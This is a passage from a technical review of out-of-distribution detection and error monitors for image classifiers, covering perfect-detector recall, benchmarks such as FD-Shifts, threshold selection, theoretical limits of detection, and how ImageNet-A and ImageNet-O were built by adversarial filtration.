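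The perfect detector needed no training because the researchers already knew which images came from the OOD sets. They rejected all of those and accepted the rest. They calculated the detector's recall (the share of the classifier's errors that it rejected) and its precision (the share of its rejections that were errors).

For new classes, precision was always 100%, but the median recall over the 18 experiments was below 93%, so in at least half of them a detector with a perfect benchmark score missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. Recall was even lower for changed appearance and for attacks. Precision also fell in these cases, because the classifier had labelled many of the rejected images correctly.

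The classifiers' ordinary accuracy explains much of the result for new classes. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) used the same pretrained networks and reports accuracies of 92% to 93% on CIFAR-10, 88% to 89% on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-100. If a test contains equal numbers of ID and novel images, a classifier with 93% accuracy makes 7 ID errors for every 100 novel images, so the perfect detector catches 100 of 107 errors, or 93%. At 88% accuracy it catches 100 of 112, or 89%, and at 73% it catches 100 of 127, or 79%.

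Recall falls further when the OOD images differ in appearance, because the network makes fewer errors on them. It mislabels 4,480 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at three times their original brightness, and 630 of the 10,000 originals. The perfect detector catches 4,480 of these 5,110 errors, or 88%. It also rejects 5,520 images that the network labelled correctly, so its precision is 45%.

Real detectors discard good answers in the same way. Yang and colleagues set seven detectors to reject 75% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. Every detector then discarded a significantly larger share of the correctly labelled images that were corrupted or restyled than of the correctly labelled ordinary ones.

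### How the mix of inputs changes the result

The share of errors that a perfect novelty detector catches depends on how many of the inputs are novel. For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy on in-distribution (ID) inputs gets 5% of them wrong, and the detector catches none of these errors because the inputs aren't novel.

| | Half the inputs novel | 1% of inputs novel |
|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 1,000 | 990 |
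| Novel inputs | 1,000 | 10 |
| Errors on ID inputs, all accepted | 50 | 49.5 |
| Errors on novel inputs, all rejected | 1,000 | 10 |
| Share of errors caught | 1,000 of 1,050 (95%) | 10 of 59.5 (17%) |
| Error rate without the detector | 52.5% | 5.95% |
| Error rate among accepted inputs | 5% | 5% |

The classifier and the detector are identical in both columns. If π is the share of novel inputs and a is the classifier's accuracy on ID inputs, then

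$$\text{recall}=\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)(1-a)}$$

OOD benchmarks often contain about as many OOD images as ID images, or more. A car on its usual roads probably meets new classes far less often, so the right-hand column is closer to its situation. In that column, the detector lowers the error rate only from 5.95% to 5%. A novelty detector of this kind cannot bring the error rate among accepted inputs below the classifier's ID error rate, however high its AUROC.

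An adversary can exploit the remaining errors without using novel inputs. The detector accepts ordinary images, and 5% of those produce an error, so an adversary who keeps trying ordinary images will soon find one that does.

For altered images, the result depends on whether they count as OOD. Guérin and colleagues (2022) count attacked images as OOD, so their perfect detector rejects all of them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which Guérin co-wrote, instead lists adversarial attacks as a source of errors inside the in-distribution (ID) domain. Suppose a classifier is tested on 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 attacked ones, and it gets 50 of the ordinary images and all of the attacked ones wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors if attacked images count as OOD, and none if they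 count as ID. The recall that Guérin and colleagues report for attacks is therefore a best case, since it assumes a detector that recognises every altered image.

### Monitors ranked by the errors they catch

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors: MSP, the energy score, the Mahalanobis score, ReAct with MSP, ReAct with energy, and Outside-the-Box. ReAct caps unusually high feature values before the network computes its logits. Outside-the-Box draws the smallest boxes that enclose the training images' features and rejects any input whose features fall outside them.

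The researchers compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once by how well they found OOD inputs and once by how well they found errors. The two comparisons gave different rankings. Outside-the-Box was clearly the most cautious monitor, with the highest recall, at finding errors but not at finding OOD inputs. ReAct's advantage over plain MSP and plain energy was also clearer in the error comparison. An engineer who picked a monitor from the OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one.

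A monitor meant to find errors should be built only from images that the classifier gets right. The ResNet misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. These tend to be outliers in feature space, so a box that encloses them also encloses a lot of empty space around the correctly classified images. When Guérin and colleagues left out the misclassified training images, the average recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor rose slightly, from 75% to 77%. Its average precision stayed at 68%, although a statistical test found a slight decline.

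Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider comparison. They point out that several research fields try to catch a classifier's failures but test their methods separately. Misclassification research mostly uses ordinary test images, while OOD detection research uses only new classes. Their benchmark, FD-Shifts, tests methods from all these fields on ordinary images, corrupted images, unseen subclasses of known classes, and new classes both near to and far from the known ones.

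FD-Shifts scores each method by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). Coverage is the share of inputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the classifier's error rate on them. AURC averages the risk over all thresholds, and lower is better. For example, if a monitor ranks four images from most to least trusted and the classifier gets only the third one wrong, accepting one, two, three and then four images gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 14.6%. Ranking the misclassified image last would reduce the average to 6.3%. A more accurate classifier also lowers the AURC, which is deliberate, because preventing an error is as useful as catching one.

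The table shows some of the results for a vision transformer, as average error rates.

| Test | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras, ordinary images | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| Wildlife cameras, new classes | 26.7% | 36.0% |
| BREEDS (grouped ImageNet classes), unseen subclasses | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet as new classes | 20.8% | 18.5% |

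Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method beat simple softmax scores across a realistic range of failures. Methods from OOD research did best on far new classes but lost most of that advantage on near ones. For the new-class tests, they removed the ID images that the classifier got wrong. Those results therefore measure how well a monitor separates new classes from correct answers, and exclude the ID errors that a perfect novelty detector misses.

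They also found that earlier comparisons may have underrated MSP because of rounding. A transformer's top probability is often so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1, and the monitor can no longer rank those images. On CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised MSP's error-detection AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%.

Later studies with newer detectors support the main finding. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores under the FD-Shifts protocol. Scores based on softmax probabilities did best at finding misclassified ID images, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Other scores did best at detecting new classes. On convolutional networks, these were the energy score and the largest logit for near sets, and scores based on the geometry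 of the features for far sets.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tested 19 existing scores on ImageNet classifiers, using corrupted images, drawings and other renditions, and photographs that earlier researchers had selected as difficult. All the images show known classes, so every error is a wrong label on a familiar kind of object. With the transformer ViT-B/16, MSP had an average AUROC of 85.4% for separating errors from correct answers. The energy score averaged 77.4%, and the Mahalanobis score averaged 42.3%, which is worse than guessing. With ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score reached 80.7%, still below MSP's 85.3%.

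Features can still add something to MSP. Shin and Kim's own method, CANARY, removes the main directions in which the training features vary, then measures how typical an image's features are of the class the network predicted. Combining this measurement with MSP raised the AUROC by less than 0.1 points on ViT-B/16 and by 0.9 points on EfficientNet-B4, where MSP was weaker. CANARY can't catch an input whose features are fully typical of the wrong class. An attacker can produce such an input with the feature-matching method that Tramèr and colleagues recommend. Shin and Kim leave adversarial tests to future work.

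If one score is better at finding errors and another at finding new classes, a monitor can use both. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept an input only if it passes thresholds on both an OOD score and MSP. Their tests mix ID and OOD images, and they count an accepted OOD image and an accepted misclassification equally as failures. On ImageNet, adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP lowered the average error rate from 9.8% to 7.7% with far-OOD images in the mix, but only from 24.1% to 22.6% with near-OOD images. These gains are optimistic because the researchers use the test data to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result worse.

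### Choosing a threshold for unknown threats

An engineer has to set a single threshold before the monitor goes into use. Guérin and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of monitors by choosing the best threshold for each test, which nobody can do for a threat that has not yet appeared.

Dang and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took 24 combinations of training dataset, network and monitor, and exposed each to the same nine types of OOD data as in the 2022 experiments, one at a time. For every threat they chose the threshold on four different tuning sets:

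- ID images only
- ID images and examples of the threat itself
- ID images and examples of the eight other threats
- ID images and examples of all nine threats

The monitor always had to reject the classifier's errors, whatever their source. Thresholds tuned on ID images and the actual threat worked best. Adding the other eight threats to the tuning set made the thresholds worse, and with those eight present, including the actual threat made no significant difference.

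More varied examples don't help. In one case the researchers examined in detail, the extra threats spread the scores too widely. Some threats contained heavily altered images that the classifier still labelled correctly, and others contained almost unchanged images that it got wrong. The scores of right and wrong answers therefore overlapped much more than they did under the single threat the monitor later faced.

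The rule for choosing the threshold matters too. A common choice is to maximize F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments this produced a monitor that rejected every input. Suppose a tuning set contains 800 wrong answers and 200 right ones. Rejecting all 1,000 gives a recall of 100% and a precision of 80%, so F1 is still 89%. The g-mean avoids this problem because it is the geometric mean of recall and specificity, the share of right answers that the monitor accepts. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of zero, which makes its g-mean zero.

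When an engineer doesn't know the threat, Dang and colleagues recommend tuning the monitor on ID images alone with the g-mean. This gave a better balance than the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct answers, but it did worse than tuning with examples of the threat. Published results that assume such examples are available may therefore overstate how well a monitor will work in use.

Li and colleagues saw a similar loss with their two thresholds. They tuned a monitor for a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested it with MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The monitor reached an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 31.9% for thresholds chosen on the test data. The best threshold for MSP moved from 0.927 to 0.371.

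An adversary makes the problem harder, because they can choose the threat after the engineer has fixed the threshold.

### When novelty matters in its own right

Novelty is worth detecting even when the classifier is right. Jaeger and colleagues accept an "outlier" label as the proper target in anomaly detection, where there may be no classification task or labels, and therefore no errors to count. Labels are also scarce in deployment, so a tester can measure errors only on kinds of shift for which someone has collected and labelled images. A novelty detector can also flag a shift that nobody anticipated.

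Hodge and colleagues describe another use of OOD detection, which is to prompt engineers to retrain the model and the detector and to revise the safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe). If a car starts to encounter an unfamiliar style of road sign, its engineers will want to know, even if the classifier has labelled every sign correctly so far.

A correct answer may also be a lucky guess. Suppose the CIFAR-10 network either recognises a brightened image or picks one of its ten labels at random. To reach its accuracy of 37.9% at four times the original brightness, it would have to recognise 31% of the images and guess on the other 69%. A tenth of the guesses, or 6.9% of all images, would be right by luck. An OMS test counts rejecting those images as a mistake, even though engineers would not want to rely on lucky guesses.

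A guess is more likely to be right by luck when there are fewer labels. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to label skin lesions as malignant or benign and treated photographs with ink marks as OOD. If ink reduced such a network to guessing, about half of its guesses would be right, and a monitor that rejected them all would have about half of its rejections counted as false alarms. Over many images, however, the guesses would have a much higher error rate than the other answers, so a measure such as AURC would still give a better score to a monitor that ranked them as least reliable.

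*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) excludes lucky guesses by redefining scope. An input is in scope only if the network's internal representation contains the meaningful features that its output is known to rely on. If those features are missing, the system discards the output, even if it is correct. To use this definition, engineers first have to establish which features the network uses, whereas the 2022 definition needs only labelled images.

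Dario and colleagues now assign novelty and error to separate monitors, and add a third for the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers intend the system to work. Their example is a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The design-domain monitor checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach path. The novelty monitor compares the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image with those of the training images. The error monitor checks the network's internal values for signs of an error after it has processed the image.

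This arrangement settles part of the objection. The system should not be operating outside its design domain at all, so rejecting a correct output there takes away nothing the designers had promised. Inside the domain, Dario and colleagues use the name "OOD monitor" only for methods that examine nothing but the input and data about it. MSP, the energy score and the Mahalanobis score all use the network's outputs or internal features, so they are OMS monitors, and testers should judge them by the errors they catch.

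## Why a classifier's confidence and features cannot settle whether an input is new

The previous experiments gave the perfect detector advance information about which images were new. A real post-hoc detector has to infer this from a classifier's outputs or internal features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that these outputs and features often lack the information needed to tell whether an image is new.

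Li and colleagues argue that training teaches a classifier only to separate its own classes, so it need not represent anything else. A network trained on cats and dogs might rely on the shape of the ears and snout without representing wings or engines. If an airplane's nose happens to resemble a snout, the network may confidently label the airplane as a dog. The researchers do not think recognizing new inputs is inherently hard, since dogs look nothing like cars or trucks, but training a network only on cars and trucks does not require it to learn the difference.

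### Feature distance and label uncertainty

Feature-based detectors, such as the Mahalanobis score, measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Logit-based detectors, such as maximum softmax probability (MSP), measure uncertainty about which known label applies. Either quantity can be low for a new input and high for a familiar one.

To show the problem with features, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, cats and trucks. They then tested it on dogs as the new class. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. A classifier could tell cats from airplanes and trucks by fur and four legs, which dogs also have.

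The same reasoning explains why overlap is usually worst for near-OOD inputs. A near-OOD image shares most of its visible properties with a known class and differs only in a few details that the classifier may never have needed to learn. A far-OOD image differs in so many ways that at least some of the differences probably involve features the classifier did learn.

Logits can fail to show that an input is new. A small network trained on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Larger networks make similar mistakes. Logit-based scores for ImageNet classifiers were close to chance at detecting the "striped" images in the Textures dataset as out-of-distribution.

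The opposite error occurs with ordinary photographs that have more than one correct label. If a picture of a desk shows a keyboard and a mouse, a good classifier may give each a probability of about 0.5. MSP then makes the picture look unfamiliar, even though the probability is split only between two correct labels. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet images with several valid labels, then tested whether logit-based scores could separate them from ImageNet-OOD. The AUROC was only about 60%.

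Across 14 ImageNet networks and three OOD sets, MSP accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average at the usual threshold, and the energy score accepted more than 60%. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. The SNLI result is weaker evidence because SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, and the model may have labelled many pairs correctly.

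### How much the features contain

A poor score can mean that the features hold no sign of novelty, or that the detector fails to use one. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each of four ImageNet networks. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both ID and OOD images, which a real detector never has, and tested on images held out from the same datasets. They divided the Mahalanobis score's shortfall from a perfect AUROC into three parts:

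$$100\%-A_{\text{Mah}}=\underbrace{(100\%-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable features}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{selected}}-A_{\text{Mah}})}_{\text{irrelevant features}}+\text{other error}$$

Here A is the AUROC, and "selected" means the Mahalanobis score on a reduced set of features. The researchers ran principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, on the ID and OOD features together. They kept the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis score and the oracle.

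Irrelevant features can hide a useful one. Suppose there is one known class and 512 independent features, each with a variance of 1, and a new class differs by 4 standard deviations in a single feature. The squared Mahalanobis distance of ID images averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. The new class's average is 4² = 16 higher, which gives an AUROC of about 64%. With 32 features, including the useful one, the AUROC would be about 88%. A detector that used only the useful feature, and knew the direction of the shift, would reach 99.8%.

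The features that best detect new inputs depend on which new inputs appear. With one transformer, the 32 components that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) gives a mathematical reason. If a new class shifts the features by Δ and leaves their covariance Σ unchanged, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC depends only on the length of Σ^(−1/2)Δ, not on its direction. Nobody can work out that direction from in-distribution data alone.

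Balachandran compared a supervised linear reader with unsupervised detectors on images, text and documents, using features that recorded how a network's output changed when parts of the network were switched off. The gap between the reader and the detectors was about 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, 28.7 points for a new newsgroup about Mac hardware, and between 2 and 10 points for most near-OOD sets. Balachandran had earlier reported that the gap widened as OOD data came closer to the training data, but retracted this after finding that the measure of closeness was itself a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

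Li and colleagues' oracle can only draw a flat boundary, so they go too far in calling its remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. If ID features formed a ball and OOD features a shell around it, the oracle would do no better than chance, while distance from the centre would separate the two perfectly.

The oracle can also make the features look more useful than they are. It trains and tests on images from the same OOD dataset, so it may learn to recognise that dataset instead of novelty in general. Lee and Kang (2026) tested this in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* by fitting a linear detector on several OOD datasets and testing it on one left out of training. They compared the detector with VarRatio, a score that uses only ID data.

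| Detector | ImageNet AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no OOD data | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| Linear, fitted on the OOD dataset it is tested on | 98.9% | 94.5% |
| Linear, fitted on other OOD datasets | 91.7% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, the detector keeps only about a quarter of its gain over VarRatio when the dataset changes. On CIFAR-100, fitting the detector on other OOD data makes it worse than using no OOD data. The oracle gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a better detector could gain. But Lee and Kang's result supports the practical part of Li and colleagues' argument, because features that detect one kind of novelty often fail to detect another.

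The choice of detectors also matters. *MOOD* (2026), a study of models that predict material properties, compared a linear probe with the average of 15 detectors. In two tasks, the probe found a signal that the detectors missed, with a gap of at least five points. Neither task met that cutoff under a stricter definition of the gap.

### Attempts to repair the detectors

Li and colleagues also tested several common remedies. Outlier exposure adds a set of OOD images to training and penalises the network for being confident about them:

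$$L=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

ℓ is the usual classification loss, and u gives every known class the same probability. Training a CIFAR-10 network this way improved detection on most new-class datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on images of known classes whose appearance had changed. A car with such a network might recognise new objects more often but read ordinary signs less reliably in fog.

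An extra "none of these" class has a similar limitation. In one experiment, a network learned to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty about which model is right given limited data. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears with unlimited in-distribution data, even though inputs can still show new kinds of objects. They showed this with a Bayesian final layer that sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks. As its training data grew, its out-of-distribution detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network. The objection is less convincing for ensembles of whole networks. Enough data can determine the parameters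 of one linear layer, but deep networks that agree on every familiar input can still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Adding the Mahalanobis score to MSP helped some networks on Textures but did not clearly help on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. *CORE* (2026) presents more optimistic results for such combinations. It separates the part of the features that determines the classifier's confidence from the rest, and finds that the rest also contains information about whether an input is new. A score that combines the two averaged 84.9% AUROC over five settings and ranked first in three. This is evidence that classifiers keep some information they don't need for their labels, but they may not keep the information needed to detect a particular new class.

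A generative model seems better suited to the task, because it estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. But the odds that an input is OOD depend on two distributions:

$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})}\cdot\frac{p(\text{OOD})}{p(\text{ID})}$$

A model of the training data gives only p(x | ID). Li and colleagues illustrate the consequence with ID data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD data from one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. An accurate model of the ID data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left assigns higher density to smaller values and reaches 92.1%. If the OOD data were centred on −2 instead, the accurate model would still score 85.5%, but the wrong one would fall to 7.9%.

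The same conflict appeared in real features. Replacing the measured covariance in the Mahalanobis score with a cruder one made the score a worse model of ImageNet but a better detector of ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, did reasonably well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct the textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

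Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a system should detect a shift or cope with it. For a noisy image of a known class, a correct label is usually more useful than a rejection. They think adding a class for inputs to reject is reasonable when engineers can collect representative examples of those inputs, which is unrealistic for the open road. They also recommend pretraining on many classes, although they do not think it solves the problem.

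### Networks pretrained on broad data

A network trained on broader data has more features for recognising new inputs. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels on internet-scale data. With this model, MSP accepted 56.2% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, compared with 77.4% with ResNet-50. The oracle still had an error above 5%, and the best real detector scored below it.

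More recent models show the same pattern on harder images. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested DINOv3-7B, which has about 260 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, on their 655 mislabelled ImageNet photographs. With the best of 21 detectors for each network, the acceptance rate was 80.2% for ResNet-50 and 64.4% for DINOv3-7B. The image-text models in the same study could separate most of these objects only when given the objects' true names, so someone still had to specify what to look for.

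Broad pretraining helps most when the training images are all of one kind, such as X-rays, where even a far-OOD image can overlap with them. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits. Because every training image was medical, features that identify medical images did not help tell the classes apart. The paper proves that a perfectly compressed representation, which keeps only what the labels require, discards those features completely. Real training compresses less, so the theorem describes a limiting case.

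Leaving a pretrained network unchanged avoids this loss, but the detector can then miss new classes within the domain. In the same study, a detector using unmodified DINOv2 features accepted only 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images of new classes within the domain. The researchers therefore suggest using pretrained features to check the domain and a trained classifier's features to check the class. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports nearly the same rates, 1.09% and 81.21%, for a detector based on a pretrained network, and describes detecting new classes within a domain as largely unsolved.

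Additional training on the known classes can also make detection worse. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that fine-tuning DINOv2 on ImageNet lowered its performance on three of four OOD sets. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that detectors trained without labels fail when what the network learned shares no information with the labels that define the known classes. Detection also depends on what the training data covers. *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones on industrial photographs of almonds.

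Li and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for broadly pretrained models on near-OOD inputs, but these models can detect almost all inputs from a plainly different domain.

### What ID data alone can establish

Li and colleagues blame the choice of method, but theory suggests that the lack of OOD data is also a problem. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extending a 2022 conference paper) proves that if ID and OOD inputs can overlap, a detector trained only on ID data cannot, in general, approach the best possible performance as the data grows.

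Suppose 10% of ID inputs fall in some region, and half of all inputs in use are OOD. If no OOD inputs fall in that region, the detector should accept everything there, since rejecting it would add 5 percentage points of error. If half of the OOD inputs fall there, the detector should reject everything there, since accepting it would add 25 points of error and rejecting it adds only 5. The training data is identical in both cases, so no amount of it can determine which rule the detector should use.

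Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that detection can remain unlearnable even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap, because they can be arbitrarily close together. Detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than some known distance τ from every possible ID input. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example then never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. Fang and colleagues likewise find detection learnable when OOD images differ clearly in both class and style.

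This rule may need an impractical amount of data. If images vary in 20 independent ways and τ is a tenth of the range of each, covering every combination could take about 10²⁰ examples. The theorems therefore make good far-OOD results plausible but do not guarantee them for a particular detector.

Li and colleagues' tests measure how often natural images from fixed collections overlap with the training data in a network's features, and none of the tests involves an attacker. An attacker could exploit that overlap without altering anything, for example by showing dogs to the network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. The distance rule would stop any OOD input that stays more than τ away from every training example, even if an attacker chose it, but it would accept a new object that the attacker could bring within τ of a training example.

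## ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O: ordinary photographs selected because models fail on them

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O are collections of unaltered images that Hendrycks and colleagues chose because a standard network, ResNet-50, fails on them. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images of known ImageNet classes that the network mislabels. ImageNet-O has 2,000 images of unknown classes that the network assigns to a known class with high confidence. Selecting ImageNet-A resembles a classifier-directed attack, because the researchers did not consider any detector, whereas selecting ImageNet-O resembles a detector-directed attack on MSP.

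### Adversarial filtration, step by step

Adversarial filtration means collecting many candidate images, running a fixed model on them and deleting those it handles correctly. For ImageNet-A, the researchers first picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that any confusion between them would be a glaring mistake, like labelling a Persian cat as a candle, rather than a minor one, like labelling a Norwich terrier as a Norfolk terrier. They then used users' tags to download images from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. For the dragonfly class, the number of images fell as follows.

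| Step | Dragonfly images left |
|---|---|
| Download from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Delete those that ResNet-50 gets right | 8,925 |
| Limit how often each confusion appears | 1,452 |
| Choose clear images by hand | 80 |

Two versions of ResNet-50 each classified ten crops of every image. The researchers removed an image if either network classified even one crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. About 11% of the dragonfly images remained.

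Next, the researchers kept at most 15 images of each confusion, such as one particular wrong label for a dragonfly. This left 1,452 images, with at least 97 different wrong labels among them. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes picked valid, high-quality images that showed only one class. They stopped at 80 for lack of time, although hundreds more would have qualified.

An attacker could skip the third step, because one confusion that works is enough. Even the final 80 images are about one in 1,000 of those downloaded, so someone who drew 1,000 at random from the same download would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one.

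### Selecting images of unknown classes

To build ImageNet-O, the researchers removed all ImageNet-1K images from ImageNet-22K. They ran ResNet-50 on the rest, kept the images with a high MSP and chose the clearest by hand. One shows a Tyrannosaurus that resembles the known class "triceratops". ImageNet-22K and ImageNet-1K came from the same process, so a detector has few differences in style to exploit. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues later found a known class in a fifth of the ImageNet-O images they sampled, so some labels are doubtful.

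An ImageNet-A image causes an accepted error only if it also gets past the detector, and the filter did not select for that. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows three examples from a related network, which labelled a stingray as a volcano with 88% confidence, a lynx as a park bench with 73% and a garter snake as a stone wall with 32%. An MSP threshold of 50% would reject the snake image and accept the other two.

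### Scores then and now

Hendrycks and colleagues measured detection on ImageNet-O by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), with OOD images as the positive class. Random scores give an AUPR equal to the share of OOD images in the test. The test has 2,000 OOD images and 10,000 validation images from the 200 known classes, so that share is 16.67%.

| Network | ImageNet-A accuracy | ImageNet-O AUPR with MSP |
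|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.5% | 16.67% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% | 16.11% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17% | 16.20% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | 18.00% |
| DeiT-base, a transformer | 28.2% | 24.8% |

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% accuracy on normal photographs of the same 200 classes. The researchers estimated that their graduate students would get about 90% on ImageNet-A.

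The best models of 2025 reached that level. *Perception Encoder* (2025) tested models zero-shot, meaning they compare an image with the class names without training on ImageNet's labels. *DINOv3* (2025) used linear probes, which keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a final layer on ImageNet. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning CLIP.

| Model | Source | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A |
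|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore G, zero-shot | *Perception Encoder* | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| SigLIP2-g-opt, zero-shot | *Perception Encoder* | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PEcore B, zero-shot | *Perception Encoder* | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| DINOv3, linear probe | *DINOv3* | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| Franca, linear probe | *DINOv3* | 84.8% | 56.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot | *The Geometry of Robustness* | 68.4% | 50.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, ordinary fine-tuning | *The Geometry of Robustness* | 81.3% | 36.6% |

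*Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) explains that the usual ImageNet-A test restricts the model to the 200 selected classes, while the validation test lets it choose from all 1,000. PEcore G's higher score on ImageNet-A therefore doesn't mean that those images are easier.

Differences between models are more informative, and they show that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on selected images. DINOv3 beats Franca by 3.6 points on the ImageNet validation set but by 30.4 on ImageNet-A. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its validation accuracy by 13 points but lowered its ImageNet-A accuracy by 13.5.

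Some of the progress may come from training on these or similar images. Li and colleagues warn that training data from the internet can come from the same public websites as ImageNet-A.

Detection of unknown classes has improved less. In *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) average results across ImageNet-O, SSB-hard and NINCO. Their method, SynOOD, has an AUROC of 77.6% on these near-OOD sets and 96.2% on the far-OOD sets.

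### Is ImageNet-A in-distribution?

ImageNet-A is ID by the usual benchmark rule because all its classes are known, so a perfect novelty detector would accept every image. However, the images came from other websites and were then filtered, so the dataset is not ID by origin. *LAION-C* (2025) describes ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O as "in some sense OOD", and Liang and colleagues say that ImageNet-A comes from a distribution distinct from ImageNet's.

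Hendrycks and colleagues measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means μ and covariances Σ of two image sets in a network's feature space:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The FID between ImageNet's validation and test sets is 0.99, while the FID between ImageNet-A and the validation set is 50.40. The collections clearly differ, but the individual images in ImageNet-A need not be unusual, because selection alone can produce a large distance. Suppose someone draws numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and keeps only those above 2. The selected numbers have a mean of about 2.37 and a variance of about 0.11, so the same formula puts them about 6.1 from the original distribution, even though all of them were drawn from it. A collection's high FID is therefore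 not enough to decide whether a monitor should reject a particular image in it.

### Hard images, ordinary errors and wrong labels

ImageNet-A also differs from the set of images that ResNet-50 gets wrong on the ordinary test set. The size of that set depends on how many such images the test set happens to contain. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ImageNet's test images were too few for their purpose, because the first filter would have left some classes with no images. Many of ResNet-50's errors on the test set are confusions between similar classes, and others are correct answers that the benchmark marks as wrong. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong.

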